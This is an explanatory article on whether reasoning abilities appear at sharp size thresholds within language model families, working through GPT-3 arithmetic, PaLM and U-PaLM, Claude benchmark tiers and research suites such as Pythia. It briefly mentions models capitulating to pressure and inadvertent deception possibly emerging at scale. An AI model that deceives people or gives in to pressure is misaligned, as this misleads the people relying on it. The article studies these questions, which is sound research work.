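# Whether reasoning abilities appear at a sharp size threshold within a single AI model family

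## What does it mean for an ability to appear at a threshold within one model family?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually release such models in several sizes under one name, and the larger sizes usually score higher on tests. On some reasoning tests, only the largest model succeeds. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether such results show that an ability appears at a threshold of size, or whether they come from the scoring method, differences in training, or chance.

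### Size, compute and loss

The network reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, so a "13B" model has 13 billion. In pre-training, the developer runs a vast amount of general text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. Post-training then uses narrower material, such as sample answers to instructions, or problems on which reinforcement learning rewards a correct solution. Most early results on thresholds come from models that had only been pre-trained.

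Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training. For an ordinary network, it is roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens needs about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs. Within a family, parameters and compute usually rise together, but one can change without the other. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cite Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but used similar training compute. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count further because they use only some of their parameters (the active parameters) for each token.

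Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over a text, so lower is better. Loss falls very regularly with scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, found that loss followed a power law in training compute, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor lowered the loss by a roughly fixed proportion. The paper's models extended the known trend by two orders of magnitude with only slight departures from it. Because loss fell so smoothly, leaps on particular tasks came as a surprise.

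### Why compare siblings

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains or releases under one name, with a broadly shared design and training recipe. Models in the same family are siblings, and the ordered set of sizes that a study compares is a size ladder. GPT-3 is an unusually clean example. Brown and colleagues trained eight siblings, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained each on 300 billion tokens, with a context window (the most text a model can handle at once) of 2,048 tokens. The larger siblings had more and wider layers, and the developers trained them with larger batches of data and lower learning rates because large networks train better that way.

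Models from different companies differ in much more than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's LaMDA, at 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, at 175 billion, scored near chance, while PaLM, a later Google family, scored above chance with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. A plot of these three models by size alone would make the ability seem to disappear as models grow. PaLM probably did better because its training data held more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and because it splits numbers into single digits. Each of these differences is a confound, a difference other than size that could itself produce the gap. Nobody had separated their effects by experiment, because the training runs would have cost too much.

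Comparing models within one family removes such confounds to the extent that the developer trained them the same way. Training the small models on the outputs of the large one, or giving one size more post-training than another, reintroduces the confounds.

### The definition of 2022 and its examples

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some critical size, then rise well above it. They compare this to a phase transition in physics and conclude that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also call a technique emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

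Their survey gives a size for each ability it lists. Four entries, all from comparisons within a family, concern arithmetic, truthfulness and multi-step reasoning.

| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
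| Truthful answers on the TruthfulQA test | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Gain from chain-of-thought on math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

These figures mark where an ability first appears, which can be well short of competence. For the addition tests, Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 random problems per task, put 50 solved examples in the prompt, and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8.4 percent and the 175-billion-parameter model scored about 80 percent. The larger model's score fell to about 25 percent on four-digit problems and about 10 percent on five-digit problems.

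The TruthfulQA entry depends on the model family. Its creators chose questions to trip up GPT-3, and no GPT-3 model beat random guessing. Small Gopher models did not either, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. The LaMDA entry measures the difference between scores with chain-of-thought prompting and scores with plain prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate steps, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. This gave the smaller LaMDA models no advantage over plain prompting, but it did help models with 68 billion parameters or more.

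These results come from models of 2020 to 2022. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data or training might lower it. Their survey includes examples of lower thresholds. Fine-tuning on written instructions at first helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon obtained a similar effect at 11 billion with a different architecture. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum, the method began to help on eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size that GPT-3 needed for three-digit addition without it. By 2025, small models routinely did simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5 to 100 percent accuracy on simple addition for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with no instruction tuning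 or special training in arithmetic.

The definition has held up better than the numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it, but notes that other researchers attribute the suddenness to the choice of metric. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to the word "emergent" because emergence in the science of complex systems does not require abrupt change. It means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler, higher-level description now predicts its behaviour, as fluid dynamics does for water without tracking molecules. In this sense, a leap in accuracy is not enough to establish emergence, which can also accompany gradual improvement. The dispute over size is more specific, and "sharp threshold" describes it better, meaning a narrow range of scale in which performance rises from near the floor to a high level, departing from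 the trend at smaller scales.

### Better, steeper, or broken

People who speak of a threshold may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The weakest meaning is that larger models in the family do better. The GPT-3 models did so on a puzzle that involves restoring a word whose letters have been shifted around in a circle, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". Scores rose with each increase in size, from 4.6 percent for the smallest model to 37.9 percent for the largest, and no single size stands out as the one at which the ability began.

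A stronger claim is that the rise is steep, meaning that most of the improvement falls within a small part of the range of model sizes. Two-digit addition fits this claim. The 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 11.9 percent of the problems, the 13-billion one 55.5 percent and the 175-billion one all of them. But scores had already risen among the smaller models, from 2 percent for the smallest to 8.9 percent at 2.7 billion, so someone watching closely would have had some warning.

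The strongest claim is that there is a break, meaning a rise that the smaller models in the family showed no sign of. The 2022 definition implies this by ruling out prediction by extrapolation, but it is much harder to establish. Three-digit addition is a possible example, since all six models below 13 billion parameters scored under 1 percent. However, the smallest model got 3 of the 2,000 problems right and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, while blind guessing among the possible sums would get about one. Both scores look like zero on a chart that runs from 0 to 100 percent. The 18 correct answers may be easy cases, such as adding a round number, so they are weak evidence of a growing skill, but they are enough to make it doubtful that the smaller models showed no sign of the rise.

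Writers do not always distinguish steep gains from breaks. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example of abrupt scaling, along with a Google family of program-writing models whose success rate rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters. Doubling the size of these models roughly doubled the score. That is a marked change after very small gains over two orders of magnitude in size, but the larger model still failed 87 percent of the time.

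A formula makes the difference between a steep curve and a break exact. Let N be the number of parameters and A the percentage of correct answers, and suppose that

A(N) = 100 / (1 + (N₀/N)^k)

Here N₀ is the size at which the model gets half the answers right, and k sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of N. In a step function, A is 0 for every N below N₀ and 100 for every N above it. The S-curve approaches this step only as k grows without limit.

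For any ordinary value of k, the S-curve and the step differ most in the scores they predict for small models. Well below N₀, the S-curve is close to 100 × (N/N₀)^k, so each doubling of size multiplies the score by about 2^k. The scores are tiny, but a test with enough problems can detect this growth, whereas a step has no growth to detect below the threshold. The S-curve formula also gives the width of the rise. The score is 10 percent when (N/N₀)^k equals 1/9 and 90 percent when it equals 9, so the model must grow by a factor of 81^(1/k) between the two scores. That is 81-fold for k = 1, ninefold for k = 2 and threefold for k = 4.

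The two largest GPT-3 models, with 13 and 175 billion parameters, scored 8.4 and 80.4 percent on three-digit addition. A curve of this form through those two points has k ≈ 1.5 and N₀ ≈ 67 billion, and it needs about a twentyfold increase in size to go from 10 to 90 percent, which is not a narrow range. Extended to smaller models, the curve predicts 0.9 percent at 2.7 billion parameters, close to the 0.75 percent that Brown and colleagues measured. At 6.7 billion it predicts 3.4 percent, but the real score was 0.9, so the actual rise from there to 13 billion was faster than the curve predicts. The two points also can't show whether the curve is right between them, because GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and a sudden jump somewhere in that gap could have produced the same two scores.

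### Linearity and breakthroughness

Judging steepness by eye is unreliable, and BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, came with two indices meant to replace it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, set out the formulas. Put the scores in order of model size and call the change from each model to the next a step. Let I be the gap between the best and the worst score, with a minus sign if the best score belongs to a smaller model than the worst. Then

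linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Linearity and breakthroughness differ only in how they average the steps between scores, with linearity using the mean and breakthroughness the median. One huge step raises the mean a great deal, which lowers linearity, but it barely changes the median. A series of scores with many tiny steps and one huge one therefore gets a very high breakthroughness. If the scores rise by equal steps, both indices equal the number of steps, which is the highest value linearity can take.

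The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives a small example for an index built in the same way as breakthroughness. Four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, so the steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points. The index is the gap between the best and worst scores, 85, divided by the median step, 10, which gives 8.5. If the steps were equal, the index would be 3.

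Applied to three of the GPT-3 tasks, with eight siblings and so a maximum linearity of 7, the formulas give these values:

| Task | Scores from smallest to largest sibling (percent) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring words with shifted letters | 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7, 37.9 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0, 4.1, 3.5, 4.5, 8.9, 11.9, 55.5, 100 | 4.1 | 33 |
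| Three-digit addition | 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 8.4, 80.4 | 2.9 | 321 |

The ranking agrees with visual inspection and has been useful for sorting tasks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compares 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern, in models of up to 175 billion parameters. It plots accuracy against perplexity, which rises and falls with loss. Accuracy on the linear tasks rose gradually as perplexity fell, while accuracy on the breakthrough tasks rose sharply once perplexity dropped below 8.

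Breakthroughness, however, has serious weaknesses as a measure of sharpness. The value of 321 for three-digit addition is high largely because the median step, which is the denominator, is only a quarter of a percentage point, or five problems out of 2,000. Without the four smallest models, which could hardly do the task, the value drops to about 11. The formula also ignores model size, so the thirteenfold gap between the two largest models counts as one step, just like the twofold gap before it. There is no natural cut-off either. One analysis that Berti and colleagues discuss accepted a task as emergent only above 100, while Berti and colleagues would consider values from 20 upwards. A high score means that most of the improvement came in a few steps between the particular models tested, but it can't distinguish a steep curve from a break.

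### Why the difference matters

Developers and outside researchers would like to learn about a large model from smaller models in the same family, which cost far less to train and test. Ganguli and colleagues explain why the smaller models may not reveal what the large one can do, even when loss changes smoothly with size. Loss averages over everything a model might write, so performance on one task, a tiny part of that total, can change quickly while the average hardly moves. They compare this to weather, which is harder to predict from day to day than as a seasonal average. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) draws another explanation from earlier work, that models acquire many separate skills abruptly and the sum of these small jumps looks smooth.

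Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful capabilities may also appear in large models even when no smaller model has shown them, so studies of harm in small models may be misleading about large ones. Wei and colleagues list inadvertent deception and the writing of harmful content among the behaviours that might appear this way.

How much a developer can learn about a large model by testing a smaller one in the same family depends on which of the three claims is true. If larger models simply do better, the developer can extrapolate the trend. If the ability rises steeply but continuously, small models still provide evidence of it, though detecting that evidence may take thousands of test problems or a finer measure than right and wrong. If there is a real break, finding no sign of the ability in the small model is no evidence that the large one lacks it, and the developer can find out only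 by testing the large model.

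## What does it show when only the largest model reaches the top tier?

Benchmark studies often sort models into tiers, which are bands of performance separated by cut-off scores. Even when scores rise steadily with model size, the largest model in a family can be the only one to reach the top tier, and readers easily take that result for a size threshold.

### A smooth curve and a cut-off

Suppose a family has models of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, and the 100-billion-parameter model is right half the time. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in size adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

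| Parameters | Log-odds | Odds (right to wrong) | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −6 | 1 to 400 | 0.2 |
| 10 billion | −3 | 1 to 20 | 5 |
| 100 billion | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 billion | 3 | 20 to 1 | 95 |

These scores fit the earlier S-curve formula with N₀ = 100 billion and k ≈ 1.3. The curve rises from 10 to 90 percent over a 29-fold increase in size, with no sharp threshold in that range.

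If the top tier starts at 80 percent, only the largest model qualifies. The curve crosses 80 percent at about 290 billion parameters, but that size matters only because someone chose 80 as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 percent, two models qualify, and the supposed threshold moves to somewhere between 10 and 100 billion parameters. With a cut-off of 96 percent, no model qualifies.

Adding a model to the family can also change whether the largest one is alone in the top tier. A model with 300 billion parameters would score 81 percent and join it there. A model with 200 billion would score 71 percent and miss the top tier, but it would cut the largest model's lead over the next model from 45 points to 24.

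Whenever the largest model has the best score, any cut-off between that score and the second-best puts it alone in the top tier. In the invented family, this is true of every cut-off from just above 50 to 95 percent. Researchers who fix the cut-off before testing can't choose it to suit the scores, but a pass or fail still doesn't show how far each model was from the cut-off.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from outside reasoning. It measures how well a pattern in a model's internal activity tracks capitulation, or giving in to pressure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three Llama models of increasing size scored 0.569, 0.655 and 0.710. Only the largest cleared the paper's bar for a usable signal, although the last increase was smaller than the first. In the Qwen family, the scores stayed flat at 0.632 and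 0.617 and then jumped to 0.778. The same result, with only the largest model reaching the top tier, can therefore come from either a gradual climb or a jump.

The cut-off can also come from the difficulty of the problems. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on addition and three other tasks whose problems can be made longer or shorter, and found that capability grew with model size, but less than proportionally. If the length of the longest problem a model can solve grows smoothly in this way, only the largest model will be able to solve problems that are slightly too long for the second-largest.

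### PaLM at three sizes

Many of the best-known jumps come from PaLM, whose three models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* counts 67 emergent tasks in BIG-bench, drawing on several model families including PaLM. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) looks more closely at 21 BIG-bench tasks, chosen mainly because PaLM's scores were fairly flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and rose suddenly at 540 billion. It also includes some tasks on which even the largest model scored close to chance.

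A smooth curve can produce two low scores followed by a high one. If the invented family's curve had its midpoint at 500 billion parameters instead of 100 billion, models of PaLM's three sizes would score about 0.5, 6 and 53 percent, which would look on a chart like a flat line followed by a jump.

The 21 tasks were also selected from a large collection for having the sharpest pattern, so they will include some on which the middle model was unlucky or the largest was lucky. They are reasonable candidates for a threshold, but they can't show how common thresholds are.

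Tay and colleagues then changed the training but kept the model sizes the same. PaLM had learned only by predicting the next token. They trained it a little longer on the same kind of text, with a mixture of tasks that included filling in short or long gaps in a passage and continuing a passage after reading its opening in both directions. For the 540-billion-parameter model, this took about 1.3 billion tokens and 0.16 percent more computation. They called the resulting models U-PaLM.

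At 540 billion parameters, U-PaLM beat PaLM on 19 of the 21 tasks and raised the average score from 64.3 to 67.7. The results at smaller sizes are more relevant to thresholds. On three tasks (answering commonsense questions, checking facts against evidence and spotting the odd metaphor out), U-PaLM's scores began to climb at 62 billion parameters, while PaLM's did so only at 540 billion. On detecting sarcasm and finding the moral of a fable, the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM outscored the 62-billion-parameter PaLM.

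The 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM even beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two tasks. One was to decide whether a list of turns and steps leads back to the starting point. PaLM had scored only 55.3 percent on this task, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The other was to name a shape from its drawing commands, on which PaLM had scored 44 percent. Tay and colleagues think that reading the whole prompt in both directions suits such tasks. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, U-PaLM's scores followed much the same curve as PaLM's but were slightly higher.

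By Tay and colleagues' figures for total computation, the extra training came to about 1 percent of the original for the 62-billion PaLM and 0.1 percent for the 540-billion one, which may have helped the smaller model catch up. But 1 percent is tiny compared with the more than eightfold difference in training compute between the two models. On the tasks where the jump moved, the 62-billion model was already large enough but needed a different kind of training.

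### Claude 4.5 on competition mathematics

A more recent example comes from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, whose members are Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested all three as background to a study of text compression. These are some of their results:

| Test | Problems | Haiku 4.5 (percent) | Sonnet 4.5 (percent) | Opus 4.5 (percent) |
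|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 90.3 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| MATH (competition geometry) | 479 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science, four options) | 198 | 29.3 | 28.3 | 33.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 257 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,158 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| AIME (competition problems with whole-number answers) | 90 | 57.8 | 52.2 | 94.4 |

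On AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, only Opus would reach a top tier set at 90 percent. Haiku's score corresponds to 52 correct answers, Sonnet's to 47 and Opus's to 85. Wilson's method, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, gives 95 percent intervals of 47 to 67 percent for Haiku, 42 to 62 for Sonnet and 88 to 98 for Opus. The luck of which problems were in the set could easily explain Haiku's lead over Sonnet, but not Opus's much larger lead over both.

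This still isn't emergence in the 2022 sense, which requires the smaller models to lack the ability, because Haiku and Sonnet each solved about half the problems. It's also unclear whether the rise is steep, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. On a curve as steep as the invented family's, going from 52 to 94 percent would take an eightfold increase in size, but outsiders can't tell whether Opus is two, eight or twenty times as large as Sonnet.

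The other tests show no comparable jump. On GSM8K, all three models score near the maximum, which leaves little room for a jump. On GPQA, they score near the 25 percent expected from guessing. The margins of error for Haiku and Sonnet include 25 percent, while the one for Opus starts just above it, at 27.6. A tier for models clearly better than guessing would therefore contain only Opus, even though it answered just nine more questions correctly than Haiku.

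The GPQA scores are also suspiciously low. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that the best current models score above 90 percent on that test, so scores of about 30 percent for three recent models suggest a fault in the prompts or the marking. Such a fault could have affected other tests too, and may not have affected all three models equally. Rinberg and colleagues ran each model once per problem with the randomness of its output set to zero, but they warn that even this did not give consistently reproducible answers on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. The AIME gap is too large to dismiss, but it would be more convincing if it appeared again with a different test set-up.

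Rinberg and colleagues also sorted the problems into tiers of difficulty. They called a problem easy if all three models solved it, medium if Haiku failed but a larger model succeeded, hard if only Opus succeeded, and very hard if all three failed. On the hard tier, Opus scores 100 percent by definition and the other two score zero. The tier suits their purpose of finding problems where Haiku could learn from Opus, but it can't serve as evidence of a threshold, because it would show the same pattern whatever the relation between size and skill.

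Even if all three models were equally good, the largest would be the only one to solve some problems, just by luck. If each model had a 50 percent chance on every problem, this would happen on about an eighth of the set, or 11 of the 90 problems. The actual hard tier has 28 AIME problems, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but it could account for some of them.

A further experiment shows that Haiku could overcome some of its failures. Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku ask itself ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, answer them without help from Opus, and revise. It then solved about 11 percent of the medium and hard AIME problems. On a set of 12 medium and hard number theory problems, it solved 8 on average. The extra computation probably helped, but the model was the same size.

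The tiers don't quite match the scores, either. The very hard tier contains 17 AIME problems, yet Opus missed only five. This is probably because the tier definitions don't cover problems that Haiku solved but a larger model missed. There must be 13 of these, because Haiku solved 52 problems and only 39 count as easy. If those 13 were put in the very hard tier, the tier counts and the scores agree to within one problem.

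### When a new version makes the jump

Rinberg and colleagues ran the same 90 AIME problems on an older set of Claude models. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 3.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 46.7 percent. This time the largest gap was between Haiku and Sonnet, but Haiku also belonged to an earlier generation. Opus 4, from May 2025, solved 42 problems, and Opus 4.5, from November, solved 85. That gain of 43 is larger than the 38-problem gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

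Wiemann and colleagues found a similar pattern on a harder test, DiscoverPhysics, which has 22 simulated worlds with laws of motion unlike those of the real world. In each, a model places particles, observes their motion, and plans further experiments. It then submits a written explanation of the law and a program that predicts the motion. A run passes only if the prediction error is below 10 percent of the variance in the particles' paths and a judge model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. Each model tried each world five times.

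| Model | Runs passed (percent) | Worlds passed at least once in five tries (percent) | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7 | 36.4 | 0.59 |

Among the Claude models, only the largest, Opus, passes with any regularity. Sonnet passed 2 of its 110 runs and Haiku none, which is too small a difference to rank them. But GPT-5.5 is as far ahead of GPT-5.4 as Opus is of Sonnet, and the names of the two GPT models differ only in version number. OpenAI has not published their sizes, so GPT-5.5 may be larger as well as newer. The three Claude models also differ in both version (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7) and size, so the data can't separate the effects of the two.

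Wiemann and colleagues call their pass marks "somewhat arbitrary" and report average scores alongside them. Haiku and Sonnet score well above zero on explanation, so they have partial success even though they almost never pass. Opus still scores higher, and its prediction errors were also much smaller, at about 0.01 of the variance compared with around 3 times the variance for the other two models. The pass marks therefore exaggerate a difference that exists without them.

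### How many sizes it takes to see a shape

Comparing two sizes of model from the same family can reveal a gap in scores but shows almost nothing about how scores change between those sizes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AstroMind*, tested whether models could work out why a spacecraft had manoeuvred, using noisy orbital data and intelligence reports of varying reliability. The benchmark has 66 questions of this kind. Google's Gemma-3 scored 25.8 percent at 4 billion parameters and 56.9 percent at 27 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 38.1 percent at 8 billion and 67.7 percent at 32 billion.

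Liu and colleagues call the pattern threshold-like, but add that with two sizes per family they can't tell a true threshold from a steep linear trend. The arithmetic supports their caution, because a smooth S-curve and a sudden leap at 10 billion parameters fit the two Gemma scores equally well. On the smooth curve, the log-odds rise by only 1.6 for each tenfold increase in size. On a similar curve through the Qwen scores, they rise by 2.0. Both curves are gentler than the invented family's, where the figure was 3.

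The apparent threshold also depends on the question. When Liu and colleagues asked what a manoeuvre meant for another country's satellites, the larger Qwen3 model scored 49.4 percent and the smaller one 45.5, a gap of about four points, down from 30. When they asked for physical quantities such as the change in a spacecraft's speed, the larger Gemma model's typical error was still 85 percent of the true value, while Qwen3's was already down to 5 percent at 8 billion parameters. They conclude that the size at which gains become substantial varies with the training data.

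Having three sizes helps only a little. Three models give only two steps between neighbouring sizes, and the median of two numbers is their mean, so BIG-bench's linearity and breakthroughness indices are always identical. For the three Claude 4.5 scores on AIME, both are 1.4. Breakthroughness therefore can't identify a jump in families where only the largest of three models reaches the top tier.

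Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives scores for four model sizes on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 9, 16, 27 and 32. Linearity is 2.9, close to the maximum of 3, and breakthroughness is 3.3, which both suggest a fairly even climb. The largest gain is between 2 and 4 billion parameters, yet a top tier set at 30 would contain only the 9-billion model. Combining benchmarks may smooth out jumps on individual ones, so the even climb doesn't rule out a threshold on a particular task.

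*ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning in several languages, covers enough model sizes per family to compare how families scale. On its Arabic questions, Gemma 3 rose from chance at 270 million parameters to 70.1 percent at 27 billion, and its scores across five sizes increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Qwen3 gained 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, then only 1.9 more by 32 billion. Testing only the 1.7- and 8-billion models would have shown the large gain but not the plateau that followed. On the Amharic questions, most models stayed near chance at every size, which the paper attributes to poor knowledge of the language.

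### From a gap to a threshold

*OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests whether models can detect insider threats in a simulated company. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top tier, Tier A, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached Tier B. In one case, an intruder used the login details of an employee called Chris. Opus cleared Chris by comparing the intruder's device and login method with Chris's usual ones, and by identifying that Chris was working normally at the same time. The paper presents the three models as a controlled test of scale, with design and training roughly constant, and suggests that the boundary between the tiers may mark a capability threshold.

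Opus did better on this test than the other two models in its family, and the case of Chris illustrates the difference. If the advantage holds up in repeated runs, it is useful to anyone choosing between the three models.

If size is responsible, the change happens somewhere between the sizes of Sonnet and Opus, but Anthropic has published neither, so the result doesn't show at what size it happens. The result also doesn't show how sharp the change is. Sonnet and Haiku share a tier, but Sonnet may already have been better than Haiku and close to the top tier. Scores that rose smoothly across all three models could produce the same tiers.

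The claim that size caused the difference is the hardest to support. Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier release than the other two, and outsiders can't check whether Anthropic gave all three the same data and post-training, or trained the smaller ones on the outputs of a larger one. *OrgForge-IT* also reports that two models from other companies, Qwen3-Coder and Mistral Large, made the same mistake about Chris as the smaller Claude models. The mistake is therefore not unique to Anthropic's models, but this doesn't show that making a model larger would prevent it.

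A claimed threshold is more persuasive when several models lie on each side of it, because a plateau shared by many models is harder to explain by the choice of cut-off than a single model in a top tier. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested models that direct web traffic away from failing servers, and placed a threshold near 3 billion active parameters. Above that size, models of many designs reduced errors by about 88 percent. Below it, results were erratic, and one model sent users nearly eight times as many errors as doing nothing would have. But these models come from several families, so they differ in training as well as size. The boundary is also blurred, since a Gemma 4 model with 2 billion active parameters reached the plateau and a Granite model with 3 billion did not.

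## How should a comparison across sizes be designed?

Most of the tier results come from models that companies built for practical use. A study designed to look for a threshold would start with models from the same family that differ as little as possible apart from size.

### Research suites and product families

The most tightly controlled public model family for comparing sizes is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI trained for experiments. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, named 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. EleutherAI trained every model on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in batches of about 2 million. It saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so a researcher can compare models of different sizes after they have trained on exactly the same text.

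Some settings still have to vary with model size. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers and the largest has 36. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is about eight times higher for the smallest model. But differences between the models can't come from their training data. Biderman and colleagues found that, from about 45 percent of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text, while smaller models showed little of this effect.

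The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models reach higher capability but are less uniform. OLMo 2 comes in 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses the three smaller ones as a comparison within a family. The institute produced them at different times. The model list in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) dates the 7B and 13B models to November 2024, the 32B to March 2025 and the 1B to April 2025. The 1B model also has one more post-training checkpoint than the others. The same list includes the newer OLMo 3 generation in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion. Because the data and code are public, researchers can check such differences and even insert their own tasks into the training text.

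*DataDecide* (2025) has the most models of these suites, with 1,050 across 25 data recipes, 14 sizes and three random seeds, though the largest have only 1 billion parameters. It uses formulas to set the batch size and learning rate for each size, given a ratio of training tokens to parameters. With a fixed ratio, larger models are trained on more text, whereas all Pythia models are trained on the same amount. Both designs are reasonable, but a threshold can appear at a different size in each.

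Companies want each model in a product family to be as good as possible, so they may vary the data, the length of training and the post-training from one size to the next. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight releases, which provide the finished model, from open-recipe releases, which also provide what others need to repeat the training. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are open-weight, and Claude and GPT-5 are neither. Mixing models from several open families doesn't remove these differences. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalyses four open models from three families and warns that size, data, data order and training randomness all vary together.

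The models in research suites are weak, so all the Pythia models may be guessing on a hard reasoning test. Product families are therefore better for finding a candidate threshold, and research suites are better for checking whether size alone can produce one on an easier version of the task.

### Choosing the horizontal axis

For most analyses, Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring model size by the number of parameters excluding embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters. The 70M Pythia model has only 19 million other parameters, while the 12B model has 11.3 billion. Excluding embeddings therefore widens the size range from 170-fold, based on the models' names, to 600-fold.

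A comparison can plot mixture-of-experts models by total or active parameter count. The two counts can differ tenfold, which is enough to move a model across a supposed threshold.

Training compute also reflects how much text each model was trained on, so training the small models for longer changes the spacing between models in the family. But compute is an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer can use the same compute and end up with different losses.

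### Ability plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against each model's loss at successive points in training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and the same method of splitting text into tokens. The two smaller models were trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on each one.

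On each test, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model late in its training scored about the same as a larger model that had reached the same loss sooner.

On eight of the twelve tests, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which contain multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese, and the GSM8K word problems in both languages. The flat stretch on the exam questions remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of counting right answers.

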